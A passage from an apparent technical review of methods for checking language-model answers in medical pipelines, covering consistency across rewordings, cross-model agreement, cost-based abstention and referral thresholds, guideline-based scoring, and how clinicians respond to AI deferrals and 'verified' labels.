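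The maths problems show more clearly how often answers change between right and wrong. GPT-4.1's majority result differed from its original one on 3.1% of school maths problems, but at least one wording led to a different result on 15.1%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent, though neither group was fully consistent. Current models are stronger than those in the study and may be more consistent, but a builder would need to test this.

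### Right on one wording or on all of them

Faghih and colleagues also compared three kinds of accuracy. Original accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right as first worded, any-wording accuracy is the share it gets right on at least one wording, and all-wordings accuracy is the share it gets right on every wording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings each, and gets 50 right on every wording, 30 on some wordings and 20 on none. Its original accuracy could be anywhere from 50% (its all-wordings accuracy) to 80% (its any-wording accuracy), depending on which wordings the test used.

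In the experiments, any-wording accuracy was up to 30 points higher than original accuracy. Faghih and colleagues see this as evidence that models know more than a single question brings out, because a model is very unlikely to guess a free-text answer correctly. It could name thousands of cities as the capital of France, for example. But a model seldom chooses among thousands of answers. If it assigns similar probabilities to two possible dates for an event, eight or nine wordings will probably produce both, and the question will count as known. Any-wording accuracy is therefore better understood as a measure of how often the right answer is among the model's likely answers.

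All-wordings accuracy matters more than average accuracy in a high-stakes system because users don't know which wording will work. One patient may ask "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and another "Is Advil OK on blood thinners?" A system that answers only one of these questions correctly is unsafe for the patient who asked the other, even if its average score is good.

### Having the model reword the question itself

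As a remedy, Faghih and colleagues propose a single prompt in which the model first writes several versions of the question and then answers with all of them in its context. They tested it with seven models on part of SimpleQA and report that it improved performance for six. Those six models gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

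| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one. It mostly stopped declining to answer, even though the prompt told it to say when it didn't know. GPT-4o is the only model the paper doesn't count as improved, but its result in medicine might be the best of the four, because it gave fewer wrong answers and a larger share of its answers were right. GPT-4.1 gave slightly more right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by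 about one percentage point. A builder who tries this prompt should count wrong answers and refusals as well as right ones.

### When a rewording changes the question

Rewording a question is a fair test of consistency only if the correct answer stays the same. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a model that turned a question about a person's nationality into one about the person's ethnic background, which can have a different answer. On questions that require several facts, accuracy fell from 37.0% on the original wording to 27.4% on rewordings of this kind. The drift in meaning disappeared when the model that wrote the rewordings also saw the right answer and had to keep it valid.

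A builder can do the same with test questions, which come with answers, but not with a live question from a patient. The risk is greatest where a small change in wording changes the answer. For example, "What is the maximum daily dose?" and "How much do people normally take per day?" sound alike but have different answers. Someone who knows the field should therefore read at least a sample of the rewordings before anyone concludes that the model is inconsistent.

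### Changing the text around the question

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the question unchanged and putting a neutral sentence before it, which is on the same topic but gives no hint about the answer. For example, before a question about which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release a record in any year of their career.

Their measure is called cross-contextual consistency, or C3. The model answers the plain question 30 times and versions with added sentences another 30 times. C3 is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is high when the added sentences make little difference. Wu and colleagues compared it with three other signals, using AUROC:

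| Question set | Repeated runs | Rewordings | Model's stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maths | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| High-school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Biographies | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Programming | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

C3 had the highest score on every set, though its lead was often small. The clearest improvement was on SimpleQA, where the average gap between the score and the actual share of right answers fell from 39 points with repeated runs to 17 with C3. On all six sets, rewording the question did slightly worse than repeating it, perhaps because some rewordings changed its meaning.

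C3 can be high even when a model is wrong or guessing. Wu and colleagues found questions, which they call "biased", where the models gave wrong answers that the added sentences did not change. These were especially common in high-school statistics. If a model is guessing between two drugs and names each half the time, with and without the extra sentence, the two sets of answers match and C3 is close to 1. It therefore makes sense to look at the agreement share as well. None of the six question sets was medical or legal, and generating 60 answers per question takes a lot of computation for a live system.

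### Rewording compared with reformatting

Users may also lay out the same question differently, reorder its sentences or add irrelevant details. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared these changes with changes of wording, using ten models, two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that require several facts. The models worked in steps, in one of two formats. Each question had five altered versions. Two were reworded, one as a full paraphrase and the other with a few synonyms. Of the other three, one had its sentences reordered, one had a different layout and one had an irrelevant sentence added.

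When the researchers matched the versions by how much of the text had changed, rewording changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the other changes did. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, question set and format. In 1,800 runs with another model, rewording usually left the first step unchanged, and the reasoning diverged from the second step onwards. Someone who monitored only an agent's first step could therefore miss the effect.

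The size of the difference is doubtful. It was 11.1 points without the Qwen models, but only 1.1 points when Zhang and Guo tested a new model on the tasks where they expected a clear effect. When they had a second model judge part of the data again, rewording had the larger effect in just 20 of 36 combinations. Another table shows a positive difference in only 14 of 28 combinations from the original set, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 64 of 68.

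The method may also exaggerate the effect. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote the rewordings, while a fixed program made the other changes and preserved every number. If the small model sometimes changed a question's meaning, a different answer would have been appropriate. The study still gives builders good reason to include rewordings in their tests, since a system that gives the same answer when the layout changes may not do so when the wording changes.

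### Using rewordings to check a draft

Shi and colleagues use rewordings to find the point where a solution goes wrong, in a method called PPCV:

1. The model writes four rewordings of a maths problem and drafts a solution to the original.
2. It reads the draft again after each rewording. At every word, the system checks whether the model would now have chosen a different one, and picks the point of strongest disagreement.
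3. The system cuts the draft there and tries ten possible next words. For each, the model finishes the solution under the original problem and under every rewording.
4. The system chooses the answer to the original problem that the most rewordings agree with.

In one example, a player ends a card game with 50 points after losing 20, and each won round is worth 10. The draft subtracts the 20 points and gets 4 rounds, when it should add them and get 7 rounds won. The problem's official answer is 8 because it includes a lost round. Replacing the word "subtracting" led the model to the right answer.

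With Llama-3.1-8B, PPCV got 88.2% of the school maths problems right and 50.0% of the harder ones, compared with 80.6% and 37.8% for self-consistency. Most of the gain seems to come from finding a good place to restart. When Shi and colleagues kept that step but chose the answer by an ordinary majority vote, accuracy on the maths sets fell by only 1 to 2 points. It fell by 5 to 9 points when they restarted from random places instead.

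A majority vote over 40 answers to four wordings of each question is a much simpler method than PPCV. It scored 83.6% on school maths and 40.6% on the harder problems, about 3 points better than 48 answers to the original wording. A builder who already samples several answers per question could therefore try spreading them over several wordings. Unlike PPCV, this doesn't require access to the model's probabilities for each word, which many commercial services don't provide.

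Agreement across rewordings was also a fairly good check on these maths problems. More than 90% of solutions with right answers matched the answer to at least one of five rewordings, compared with about 30% of solutions with wrong answers, which would be the false acceptance rate if this rule were used as a verifier. This rate would probably be higher for recalled facts, because rewording a question can lead a model to set up a calculation differently but does not correct a dose it has learned wrongly.

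The rewordings in this study did not always keep the original meaning either. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. One rewording changes the amount of white to one and a half times the blue, which raises the total from 3 bolts to 5.

### Thirty-four models and one shared report

The most detailed medical evidence on agreement between models comes from Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They gave 34 models 169 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these questions, 104 described cases and had four options, and 65 resembled German board exam questions and had five.

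Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a report on the evidence. A separate system prepared the report by searching Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, for each answer option and summarising the findings for and against it. All 34 models received the same report for a given question, so the study tests the effect of shared evidence. No model criticised or revised its own answer.

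| | From memory | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Median entropy | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Median agreement share | 85% | 97% |
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Questions that at least 80% of models got right | 50% | 72% |
| Questions that fewer than 40% of models got right | 9% | 11% |
| Questions where the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions where at least 80% of models chose the same wrong answer | 1 | 3 |

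With the report, the entropy on a typical question was 0.13, which means that 33 of the 34 models chose the same answer. The average model also improved, so the models were not simply agreeing on wrong answers.

Small models improved the most, with Gemma-3-4B rising from 51% to 71% and Ministral-8B from 54% to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 82% to 91%, but most of the other strong models changed little. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 84%, though that drop could be due to chance. The report mainly helped weaker models reach the answers that most of the other models already gave.

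That may be why the majority vote did not improve. From memory, the most common answer was right on 153 questions (91%), more than any single model got right without the report and more than all but one got right with it. With the report, the most common answer was right on 149. The drop of four is too small and too uncertain to show that the report did harm. On one board question, 31 of the 34 models were right with the report, but another table counts the majority as wrong. For the board questions whose majority was supposedly wrong, the median agreement share from memory is listed as 15%, which is impossible with five options because the most common answer must get at least 20%. Still, the counts suggest that a builder who can afford to ask many models may gain little from also giving them all the same report.

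### Where the models failed together

On a few questions, the shared report seems to have led many models to the same error. In the worst case, the share of models answering correctly fell by 79 percentage points, or about 27 of the 34 models. On another question, the number of correct models fell from 15 to 6 while the agreement share rose from 50% to 65%. Overall, models agreed more on a correct answer for 95 questions and on a wrong answer for 11.

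Farajiamiri and colleagues examined two of the questions on which at least 80% of the models gave the same wrong answer. In one, a patient with bone cancer had a sudden fall in blood pressure after surgery, and a scan showed blockages in the arteries of the lungs. Most models chose an ordinary blood clot, but the correct answer in the key was tumour fragments. Nothing in the description distinguished the two, so the models chose the more common cause. In the other, a biopsy had found cancer in one lesion, and most models assumed the question was about that lesion when it was about a different one. At least 94% of the models had made this mistake when answering from memory, so the report did not cause it.

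In both cases, part of the problem was that the question left out information. A doctor with the images might have seen the difference, but the 34 models couldn't because they all had the same incomplete description, and agreement between models can't make up for information that none of them has.

Agreement was still informative on average. On the case questions, the median agreement share from memory was 85% when the most common answer was right and 58% when it was wrong. With the report, the figures were 96% and 67%. Farajiamiri and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 from memory and 0.87 with the report between the agreement share and the share of models that were right. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, though, because the two shares are equal whenever the most common answer is right, as it was for about nine questions in ten.

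An answer's length gave almost no indication of whether it was right. Answers given from memory had a median length of 280 tokens when right and 256 when wrong. For answers given with the report, the medians were 660 and 668.

Three radiologists also rated how much harm each of the 572 wrong options in the questions could do, and 72% of the ratings were moderate or high. Farajiamiri and colleagues describe this as the severity of 572 incorrect outputs, but the models gave 1,477 wrong answers from memory and 1,082 with the report. The 72% therefore describes the errors that were possible, and the models may have chosen the dangerous options more or less often than the harmless ones. The radiologists also agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings are a weak guide even to how harmful each option is.

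A builder who uses several models to cross-check answers should give them separate evidence where possible. If three models read the same report and agree, they may all be repeating an error in it. Models from the same family can likewise share errors when one checks another. Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest varying the searches so that different models see different evidence. Agreement would then be less likely, but it would be stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

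### Does self-criticism make answers more consistent?

None of these studies tests whether criticising and revising its drafts makes a model's answers more consistent across wordings. The closest evidence gives some reason for doubt. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model answered a question several times, criticised its answers, and wrote a final answer with all the earlier answers and criticisms in view. This made it less likely to follow the majority of its first answers, which sometimes lowered accuracy. This reflection did harm more often when the first answers were reliably right, and it helped more on difficult questions.

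The result of a self-check also depends on how the check is worded. *When to Rethink* (2026) reports that changing only the checking prompt made the same model's verdicts inconsistent on questions about images. None of the five direct checking prompts worked best on every question set. A self-check meant to reduce variation could therefore add a new source of it.

A builder can test how revision affects consistency by running 200 questions in five wordings each, which would produce 1,000 drafts and 1,000 revised answers, and comparing entropy and all-wordings accuracy before and after revision. Both measures are necessary because a revision step that changed every answer to "ask your doctor" would reduce entropy to zero without answering any of the questions. The extra calls used for revision could instead generate more drafts, so the test should also include a majority vote over drafts that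 uses the same total number of calls.

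## Deciding when to answer, revise, abstain or ask a person

Verdicts, retrieved passages and agreement between runs all provide some evidence of how likely a draft is to be right. The pipeline still needs a rule for using this evidence to decide whether to release the draft, revise it, withhold it or send it to a person. The best action depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

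### The cost threshold

Suppose a draft has probability p of being right. A wrong answer costs W, and sending the draft to a doctor costs R, mostly in the doctor's time. Releasing the draft does harm only if it is wrong, so it costs (1 − p) × W on average. Referral costs R every time. Releasing is therefore the cheaper choice when:

> (1 − p) × W < R

Dividing by W and rearranging gives the threshold:

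> p > 1 − R / W

If an error is 50 times as bad as a referral, R / W is 0.02, and the pipeline should release only drafts that are more than 98% likely to be right. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 90%. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow. The rule doesn't require an exact probability. With a threshold of 80%, the pipeline should release a draft whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

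One pipeline can use several thresholds. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost in the rule vary from case to case, so a question about a warfarin dose could have a much higher threshold than one about how to store the tablets.

Nobody can put an exact number on the harm of a misdiagnosis. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to setting such a number: limiting errors among the released answers, or setting a minimum share of questions to answer. A clinic whose doctors can review only 50 of 500 drafts a day has in effect set that minimum at 90%, and should send the doctors the 50 least certain drafts. It can then calculate the ratio its staffing implies between the harm of a wrong answer and the burden of a review.

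The basic rule also assumes that the doctor is always right. If the doctor is right on a share h of the referred cases, a referral costs R + (1 − h) × W, and the threshold becomes:

> p > h − R / W

If h is 95% and the cost ratio is still 50, the threshold drops from 98% to 93%, so a builder needs to know how accurately people answer the questions they are given.

Revision raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below a ceiling, which was about 87% in the earlier example with a keep rate of 0.97 and a repair rate of 0.20. The same calculation applies to any group of drafts with similar confidence. At those rates, a pipeline could release drafts with confidence above 98%, refer those between 87% and 98% to a person, and revise those below 87% before checking them again. The two rates probably change with confidence, so a builder should measure them separately for confident and doubtful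 drafts.

### Why confidence has to match accuracy

The rule works only if the confidence score matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model attaches 99% confidence to 100 drafts and 90 of them are right. With a threshold of 98%, the pipeline releases all 100, and the ten errors are as bad as 500 referrals, which is five times as bad as referring every draft. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

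Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so that 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are correct. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For an answer given 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and giving every answer 50% confidence always scores 0.25.

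AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If a model gave every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong one 55%, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a pipeline with a 98% threshold would refer every answer to a person, including all the right ones. A good ranking is enough for choosing the 50 least certain drafts, but a threshold that weighs the harm of errors against the burden of referrals also needs calibrated scores.

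### Scoring a diagnosis against guidelines

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, describe GLEAN, a system that produces a calibrated probability for a diagnosis. The diagnosis comes from an agent that reads a patient's history, requests examinations one at a time and then names a disease. GLEAN works in five steps:

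1. A program fetches the one or three clinical guidelines that best match the final diagnosis.
2. For each step the agent took, a judge model reads the case so far and a guideline, and answers YES or NO to whether the step was appropriate. The step's score, s, is the probability the model gives to YES, as a share of its probability for YES and NO together.
3. The system converts each score to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and adds them up. It halves the weight of a step for each step that follows it, because early steps rest on little information.
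4. A formula fitted to 100 cases with known diagnoses converts the total into a probability.
5. If that probability is too uncertain, the system fetches another guideline for the diagnosis and two for competing diagnoses, then recalculates.

Log-odds suit this task because the evidence from each step can be added to a running total. Under Bayes' rule, each new finding multiplies the odds that a diagnosis is right by a factor that depends on how strongly the finding favours it. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

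Suppose the agent diagnoses diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. The history fits the guideline (0.8), the physical examination fits poorly because the patient has no fever (0.4), and a CT scan fits well (0.9). The log-odds are 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20. With the earlier steps discounted, the total is:

> S = 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.5 × (−0.41) + 2.20 = 2.34

Converted straight back, 2.34 would mean a probability of 91%. But the judge's scores are only a model's opinions, so the system first corrects them:

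> probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × S + b))

The labelled cases determine w and b. If w were 0.6 and b were −0.4, the probability would be 73%. GLEAN runs its extra checks when the entropy exceeds 0.5. If it uses natural logarithms, that corresponds to probabilities between about 20% and 80%, so it would run them on this case. If a guideline for a competing disease then scored 0.8 on the CT step, the system would subtract a fifth of that score's log-odds, lowering the step's value from 2.20 to 1.92.

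This trigger suits research better than a hospital that requires 98% confidence to release a diagnosis. A diagnosis at 85% would get no extra checks, although it is far below that threshold. The builder could instead run the extra checks whenever a case is close enough to the threshold for new evidence to change the decision.

### How well GLEAN worked

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on hospital records of patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Two open models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, made the diagnoses and also served as judges of their own work. The researchers chose 2,000 runs from each model, half of them right. These are the results for the smaller model as they added the parts one by one:

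| Version | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability that the diagnosis is right | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| With the steps of the diagnosis in view | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| With one guideline | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Scoring each step and adding up the evidence | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| With calibration | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| With three guidelines | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| With extra checks on uncertain cases | 0.93 | 0.10 |

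Without guidelines, the model's confidence had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. In a separate test on 5,000 partly completed diagnoses, confidence ratings significantly separated right cases from wrong ones with a guideline but not without one. In the calibrated version with one guideline, replacing the guideline's full text with a short abstract lowered AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. Calibration barely changed the ranking but cut the Brier score by a third.

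The paper reports AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.956 for the two models. The smaller model's figure appears to come from running the extra checks on every case, because running them only on uncertain cases gave 0.93. The selective version used about 20 model calls per case, while a majority vote over 16 complete diagnoses used 78 and had an AUROC of 0.84. The two methods used nearly the same number of tokens, though, because guidelines are long.

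GLEAN can also choose among several diagnoses. When each model made 16 attempts per patient and GLEAN picked the highest-scoring one, average accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. Self-consistency reached about 70% with the same attempts, so guidelines account for roughly a third of the gain and repeated sampling for the rest.

The extra checks may have benefited from information a hospital would not have. Zhang and colleagues took the competing diagnoses from those the models had given to patients with the same disease. A hospital doesn't yet know which disease the patient has, so it would need another source of competing diagnoses.

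The probabilities are also too rough for a threshold of 98%. Even with the extra checks, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points on average, depending on the model and disease. Calibration also doesn't always carry over to a new model. When the larger model judged the smaller one's diagnoses, the average gap was about 12 points, compared with 5.5 points when it judged its own. A builder should refit the formula after changing either model, and fit it to the mix of cases the system will face. A formula fitted to cases where half the answers were right would probably give probabilities that are too low for an agent that is right 90% of the time.

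Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the diagnoses with scores from GLEAN beside each step. They rated GLEAN's overall usefulness 4.67 out of 5 and said the scores helped them see where to look. No clinicians reviewed the cases without the scores, so the study doesn't show whether GLEAN helped them catch more errors.

### Consulting a reference only after the model abstains

GLEAN checks every diagnosis and then examines some more closely. A design that takes less work consults outside sources only when the model labels an answer unknown. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from Microsoft Research, tested this design on 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5.5 first wrote out its reasoning without choosing an answer. It then used only that reasoning to judge each option separately as TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN. If any option was UNKNOWN, a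 program looked that option up in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms, and the model judged all the options again.

The share of questions answered correctly rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. In a test on 100 questions, only one verdict improved when the model judged the options again without the catalogue. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the catalogue produced the gain.

The published counts cast doubt on that. GPT-5.5 marked only 95 options as UNKNOWN, and 31 of those were still wrong after the second stage. The reported gain is about 96 questions, but 95 options can come from at most 95 questions. Either the second stage also changed answers the model had not marked UNKNOWN, or some of the figures are wrong. The second prompt could also help because it lets the model compare all the options and states that exactly one is correct. In one case, the catalogue returned a dental term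 for a question about X-ray positions, and the model answered correctly without using it.

The same study shows how much more accurate a model becomes when it can choose when to abstain. The figures are for judging single answer options true or false, where calling every option false would be right about 75% of the time.

| Model and information | Accuracy with no abstention | Share of verdicts given when it may abstain | Accuracy of those verdicts |
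|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from memory | 88.9% | 97.9% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, from memory | 84.3% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5, with supplied reasoning | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with supplied reasoning | 93.7% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Abstention hardly raised accuracy here, though lowering coverage should raise it, because the models seldom abstained. When working from memory, GPT-5.5 withheld 21 of every 1,000 verdicts and got about 101 of the rest wrong. The supplied reasoning raised accuracy far more than abstention did, but it came from expert explanations of the answers and may have revealed some of them.

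A builder shouldn't leave the decision to abstain to the model alone. GPT-5.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, so it helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the model made little use of that information when deciding whether to answer UNKNOWN. A threshold on a calibrated score would let the builder choose what share of questions the model answers.

### Triggering a second attempt by uncertainty

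*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) used the probabilities a model assigned to its answers to decide which questions to ask again. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 12,032 exam questions with ten options each. If it gave its chosen letter a probability below 0.6, or if the entropy across the ten letters exceeded 0.8, the program asked again. The second prompt included the first answer, noted the uncertainty, and told the model to discard that answer and solve the problem from the beginning.

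Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0% when the program asked again on 61% of the questions. This corrected 2,912 wrong answers but made 107 right ones wrong. Asking again on every question would have reached 84.4%, so the trigger avoided 39% of the second calls and lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

Much of this gain probably came from the model's poor first answers, which were only 16% right in law and 14% right in history, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The much older GPT-4o scored 70% in history, so the prompt or the way the program read the answers may have been at fault. Three other set-ups with better first scores gained only 0.9 to 2.7 points, and on an easier exam where DeepSeek-V3.2 started at 91.1%, the gain was 0.05 points. Sun's separate test of different thresholds implies that the stated ones should have flagged 76% of the questions, not 61%, so a builder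 should choose new thresholds from fresh data.

The result is still useful for comparing policies. The last column assumes that an error is 50 times as bad as a referral, and that people answer every referred question correctly.

| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Cost per 100 questions, in referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every first answer | 100% | 60.7% | 1,964 |
| Ask again when unsure, then release everything | 100% | 84.0% | 798 |
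| Release confident first answers, refer the rest | 39% | 89.1% | 273 |
| Refer everything | 0% | – | 100 |

The second attempt cuts the loss by more than half, but referring the doubtful questions cuts it much further. Even the confident answers are wrong 11% of the time, so with errors weighted this heavily against referrals, the pipeline should release none of them. Releasing them would be better only if an error were less bad than about nine referrals. The trigger is a good way to save computing, but it isn't accurate enough to approve answers in medicine.

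### What people do with the cases they receive

Cost comparisons like this one usually assume that a person who receives a referred case will handle it as if no AI were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read written cases of patients with severe breathing trouble and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

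The AI was a predictive model, not a chatbot, and gave a score for each disease. All the clinicians first treated three patients without AI. One group then saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold.

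| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral to express no opinion, yet Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it to mean the disease was absent. The diseases with visible scores may also have drawn their attention. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not.

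Experience with such tools may help. Among clinicians who had used one before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points after a deferral, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group contained more physicians, and the study was too small to tell whether experience or profession explained the difference. The experiment also favored the AI, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A working system would not have those diagnoses and would let some wrong predictions through.

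The wording of a deferral matters too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation data, found that people did better when told that the AI had deferred but not shown its prediction. The AI in that study withheld its whole output, whereas the one in Jabbour and colleagues' study withheld only part of its output. A medical pipeline that answers one part of a question and refers another should therefore name the unanswered part, for example "Not assessed: pneumonia", so that readers don't mistake silence for a negative finding.

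### Reviewing a draft with its evidence

Reviewers often see the draft and its sources as well as the question. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects reviewers' decisions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI answer with citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors but abandoned 23 right answers.

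The citations were a useful signal overall. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physician raters saw support for its answer in at least one citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But citations that seemed to support a wrong answer misled physicians. Among physicians who had started with the right answer, 23 of 25 kept it when no citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, compared with only 8 of 23 when one did.

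These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, the result is a concern for any pipeline that checks claims against documents. Errors that survive such a check often have a plausible passage behind them, and reviewers seem most likely to accept errors of this kind.

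The material shown alongside an answer also affects how well people check it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI answers about a document: the whole document, passages found by a search program, and an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both saved time, but explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the whole document may have been better for complex ones.

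*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar pattern when people judged only the cases on which a fact-checking model had low confidence. Some forms of AI help improved accuracy most when the model was right but reduced it most when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. Another form raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. Changing what the reviewer sees can therefore make referral more useful, even with the same model.

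The reviewer also needs to know the subject. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice. Their most common way to check AI answers was to compare them with guidelines and other established references, but several said they needed prior knowledge to notice an error. Some felt more tempted to accept an answer because they worked alone and had no senior colleague to ask. Sending a doubtful question about the heart to whichever doctor is free may therefore achieve little if that doctor would have asked the AI the same question.

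One sensible arrangement is to have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the draft, as the dermatologists did. This makes every change of mind visible, though it doesn't prevent bad ones, and the pipeline can send disagreements to a second reviewer. However, the reviewer must then work through the whole case, which raises R in the threshold formula.

### What a "verified" label tells the reader

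A confidence label can make people check an answer less by suggesting that someone has already checked it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about these labels. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

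The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, maths or medicine, with or without a label about its confidence or sources. The labels slightly affected how people rated the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label. The experiment didn't measure whether people went on to check the answer, so it can't show how much a label reduces checking.

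*Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which an expert checked AI-written study materials and labelled them as verified. Students appeared to rely on the label instead of checking the materials themselves, which was reasonable because a tutor they knew had done the checking. According to the study, however, a label can stay in place after the checking has become careless, for instance when there is too much material to check in the time available. Readers who trusted the label would then be less likely to notice.

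A pipeline that releases thousands of answers a day runs the same risk, and its "verified" label may mean only that one model approved another's draft. The study recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. For a medical answer, the record could read, "Dose compared with the 2026 guideline by software; kidney function not considered; no doctor has reviewed this answer."

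## Testing the pipeline before it is used

A note saying that software compared a dose with a guideline doesn't tell the reader how often that comparison catches a wrong dose. To find out, a builder has to run the pipeline on questions with known answers. A basic test goes in this order:

1. Write one set of drafts, save them, and use the same drafts to test every version of the checking step.
2. Count the answers that stayed right, that revision spoiled, that it repaired, and that stayed wrong.
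3. Compare the verifier's verdicts with the answer key, separately from the rewriting.
4. Let the pipeline decide when to stop, and use the answer key only for scoring, since a key that ends the loop also protects right answers.
5. Run a simpler method on the same questions at the same cost.
6. Repeat the test with reworded questions, and with questions where one changed fact changes the right answer.
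7. Have people who know the field grade the remaining errors by harm.

Saving the drafts matters because two sets of drafts from the same model can differ by a percentage point by chance, which is as much as revision usually gains on medical exams. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four solutions to each maths problem, stored them, and gave every checking method the same four. *BiVerify* (2026) starts nearly all its methods from the same first solution and allows each up to three rounds. It doesn't equalise the number of model calls within a round, though, so some methods can still use more computation than others.

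### Scoring the verifier separately

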